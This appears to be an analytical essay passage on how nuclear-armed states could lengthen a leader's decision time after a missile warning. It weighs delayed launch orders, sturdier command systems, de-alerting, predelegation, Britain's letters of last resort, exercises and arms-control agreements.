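Winnefeld would let a president launch immediately if the president was certain of an attack. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) propose replacing launch under attack entirely with his idea, because they think merely having the option to launch immediately pushes a president to hurry. They are particularly worried about hackers and about warning software that hides the raw data from its operators. A delay would let the operators recheck the sensors after making their first report.

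In their version, the president could give the delayed order to only some of the forces. For example, he might ready the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to avoid escalating a crisis over a false alarm. This is an odd choice, since bombers can take off and come back, and those still at their bases would probably be destroyed if the warning was true.

### What the delay would cost

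The obvious loss is the silo missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of them survive a first strike, but that result depends heavily on how many warheads Russia uses and how well they work. With two warheads aimed at each of the 400 silos, more than 200 missiles would survive only if each warhead had less than a 30 percent chance of destroying its target. It is safer to assume that most of the silo missiles would be lost. For the United States, the submarines would very probably still be enough to retaliate.

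Giving up immediate launch might also weaken deterrence. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, published a few months before Winnefeld's proposal, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argued for keeping the option. Congress had required the study, which they wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They repeat the Cold War argument that an enemy's doubt about whether the United States would launch immediately deters an attack on the silos, and add that a president with only minutes to think might answer with hundreds of weapons. Blair objects that this treats the danger of a rash decision as an advantage.

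Winnefeld's version largely avoids the problem, because Russia would still have to reckon with an immediate launch. Falcone and colleagues give up that advantage but point to another. An attacker might combine a real strike with a cyberattack on the warning system, hoping that the confusion would stop the president from responding. The president could order a delayed strike despite the confusion, so the attacker would have less to gain.

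The most serious objection is that the cancellation might fail. Winnefeld thinks his option could cause a war by mistake only if a false warning led to a launch order and then either the whole command system failed or the president was incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considers this extremely unlikely, and it would be if the events were unrelated, but a hacker who could fake an attack might also be able to block the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and reply that after a false warning the president would have hours and several working links to cancel the order. That is convincing in peacetime, but less so in a conventional war in which the enemy has already begun destroying links.

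Every submarine with the order would have to receive the cancellation. Suppose there are eight, and each has a 1 percent chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. Repeating the message for hours should make the real figure much lower.

However, a president would probably give a cancellable order more readily than an irrevocable one. Suppose he would order an immediate launch after one false alarm in a hundred, but a delayed strike after half of all false alarms. The delay reduces the risk of a mistaken war only if cancellation fails less than one time in fifty. The Navy could make the option safer by telling crews not to fire without evidence of nuclear explosions, though some crews might then be unable to confirm a real attack.

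### Weapons and command posts that last

A president who trusted his forces and communication links to survive an attack would not need to give any order while the missiles were in flight. Blair disagrees with Chambers and colleagues about launch on warning, but they all say the United States should make its command system sturdier.

Blair once served as a support officer for Strategic Air Command's airborne command post. He learned that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might disable the aircraft's controls within minutes. One of its vital antennas, a wire about three miles long, tended to jam as the crew unwound it behind the plane. The Air Force has since better protected its command aircraft against the pulse. But in 2020 Blair still expected the command network to collapse within hours of a first strike, while the submarines could last for weeks or months.

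McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, is much more confident and thinks the submarines and the many links to them would make American retaliation so likely that no leader would gamble on a surprise attack in peacetime. Both views may be right, because a president may be unable to count on using the network even if an attacker can't count on destroying it.

Blair wanted command posts on land and at sea that could operate for as long as the submarines, instead of aircraft, which have to land. He also recommended large numbers of small, cheap satellites and spare equipment to replace what an attack destroyed. He estimated that annual spending on nuclear command and warning would have to rise from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. An extra $4 billion a year comes to $40 billion over ten years, about 8 percent of the $494 billion that the United States was then expected to spend on operating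 and modernising all its nuclear forces.

In return, the president could take days or weeks to decide. Blair would use the minutes after a warning to move the president, the successors and their advisers to safety. This is a much better use of so little time, because an evacuation after a false alarm does little harm.

Mobile land-based missiles would also relieve the pressure to launch. The Obama administration considered them but decided to replace the existing silo missiles instead. Chambers and colleagues call a mobile missile the most straightforward way to make American forces much more survivable, but expect high costs and political opposition.

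A cheaper measure is de-alerting, which means altering weapons so that crews need hours or days to make them ready. NTI presents it as a way to give presidents more time, since crews can launch silo missiles in about two minutes and submarine missiles in about twelve. Chambers and colleagues warn that in a crisis both sides might race to make their weapons ready again, and that the side that was ahead might attack before the other finished. This objection is strong for a state that keeps most of its force in silos, but a state with submarines hidden at sea could lose the race and still retaliate.

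### Letting someone else decide

Predelegation, level 2 on the scale, lets military commanders order retaliation even after the missiles have landed and the president has been killed. According to Blair, every American president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept such arrangements, and senior commanders passed their authority on to generals and admirals below them. A former deputy head of Strategic Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack on his own judgement.

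For delegation to work, the military had to hold all the codes needed for a valid launch order. Launch crews like Blair's could not have known whether an order came from the president, an officer with delegated authority, or someone with no authority. Blair reports that Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, withdrew the delegated authority around 1993 but left the codes with the military. A government that restored delegation could limit the danger by naming fewer officers, allowing only a few responses, or requiring two commanders to agree.

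Britain keeps the political decision on whether to launch with the prime minister, even after his or her death. Gower, a retired rear admiral once responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the arrangements in *United Kingdom* (2019). In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies who can order a launch if the prime minister is killed. If they are dead too, or their order cannot get through, the submarine's captain can turn to the letter of last resort, which the prime minister writes shortly after taking office.

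Forces News reports that the prime minister's letter to submarine captains is believed to contain one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. The list is unofficial, and Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence, in response to a request, said it had no information on the options. Keeping the instruction secret is useful because an enemy cannot rule out retaliation even if the prime minister has decided against it.

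Before opening the letter, the captain has to complete what Gower calls a complex and exhaustive series of checks that takes considerable time. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* raises the possibility that tricksters could deceive a captain into opening it, but they would have to make the whole country appear destroyed throughout the checks. The captain cannot easily ask for confirmation, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. But he can keep listening, and he loses little by waiting another day.

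Unauthorised use is harder to rule out, because the crew can launch without a code from London. When an order arrives, two officers other than the captain have to authenticate it. This protects against a forged message or a rogue captain, but not against several officers acting together. Britain accepts that risk for one small force with carefully selected crews. The risk would be much greater for a country with hundreds of launchers or a history of military coups.

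The letter can also become outdated. A prime minister writes it without knowing who will attack or why, and a submarine already on patrol presumably keeps the old letter until it returns. A pre-selected response has the same weakness, but the prime minister can use the letter to leave the decision to the captain.

### Rehearsal and better information

Rehearsal could keep a president from spending decision time learning how the procedure works, though it would not add any time. According to Blair, officers have only one minute to brief the president on his options. *A Sobering Duty*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, says most presidents have been horrified by the existing plans for nuclear war. It is better for a president to have that reaction in peacetime, when there is still time to ask for different plans.

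Blair describes an exercise in which President Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive response, which would almost certainly have brought an all-out attack on the United States. He heard this from a retired general who had stood beside Carter. If the story is accurate, it shows why one rehearsal is not enough, because Carter would have needed to see the consequences of his order and then try again.

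Chambers and colleagues suggest annual exercises for the president's main advisers, with a former elected official or a close confidant standing in when the president is unavailable. They warn that an official who attends only once may rely too heavily on that scenario, and that leaks about a poor performance could embarrass the government. McDonnell raises a more serious danger, that training crews to respond quickly to a surprise attack could make them too ready to launch. Exercises should therefore include false alarms and cases in which the right decision is to wait.

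Faster assessment can also help, as long as people still make the decision, but it would save little time. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection of a large missile attack would add only seconds or minutes. They expect more from intelligence on an enemy's preparations, which could let advisers meet hours before a launch but might also make them more likely to believe a false alarm. Software could combine these reports and show the president what each option would do, provided warning staff could still inspect the original sensor data.

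### Agreements on missiles and command systems

Two rivals could also agree to give each other more time. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did this for Europe, but it never covered missiles on submarines, and it ended in 2019. A new agreement could keep each side's missile submarines away from the other's coast. A ballistic missile on the most efficient path takes about nine minutes to fly 1,000 km and about 16 to fly 3,000 km. Moving submarines back from 1,000 km to 3,000 km would therefore add about seven minutes, more than doubling a six-minute decision time.

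Neither side could check compliance without tracking submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find. A ban on testing ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories would be easier to verify, since radars and satellites can observe test flights. A state could still use such a trajectory in war, but without tests it would be less able to predict how the attack would go.

A promise not to attack nuclear command systems would reduce both the fear of decapitation and the danger from entanglement. States could check compliance with parts of it, such as a rule against bringing satellites close to another country's warning satellites, but not whether a rival had hidden software in their networks. A state at war would also be tempted to break the promise if the protected satellites were helping the enemy's conventional forces. Building separate satellites for nuclear and conventional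 operations would remove much of that temptation but cost more.

India and Pakistan have a limited version of such a promise. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement does not cover command posts. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

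Kimball also wants the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation and to discuss automated "firebreaks", safeguards that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Neither step seems close to happening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and he says the Trump administration has not since engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

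### Which remedies suit which states

The United States, Britain and France can use most of these remedies because their submarines do not have to fire immediately. Britain already keeps its missiles at several days' notice. The United States could add a delayed launch order at little expense, and it would gain more from a more durable command system than from a faster one. Russia and China could do much the same if enough of their mobile missiles and submarines survived an attack and could still receive orders.

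A delayed order would help North Korea much less, because an enemy could use those hours to hunt for the remaining launchers. Kim Jong Un would first need more mobile launchers, decoys and hiding places. He could then authorize a few officers near the launchers to retaliate only after confirmed nuclear explosions on North Korean territory. That would be much safer than the present law, which requires only a threat to the command system. But he would have to trust those officers with his most powerful weapons while he was still alive.

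Pakistan has an established military command, but its warning time is too short for better assessment or rehearsal to help much. Dispersed launchers, protected communications and named successors would let its leaders wait, though Pakistan would lose some weapons in a first strike.

The enemies of a small nuclear state can also reduce its incentive to delegate. South Korea's public plans to kill Kim may deter him from starting a war, but they also give him a reason to arrange retaliation that doesn't depend on him. Seoul could promise to attack the leadership only after North Korea had used nuclear weapons. But Kim might not believe the promise, and South Korea would give up one of its deterrents to a conventional invasion.
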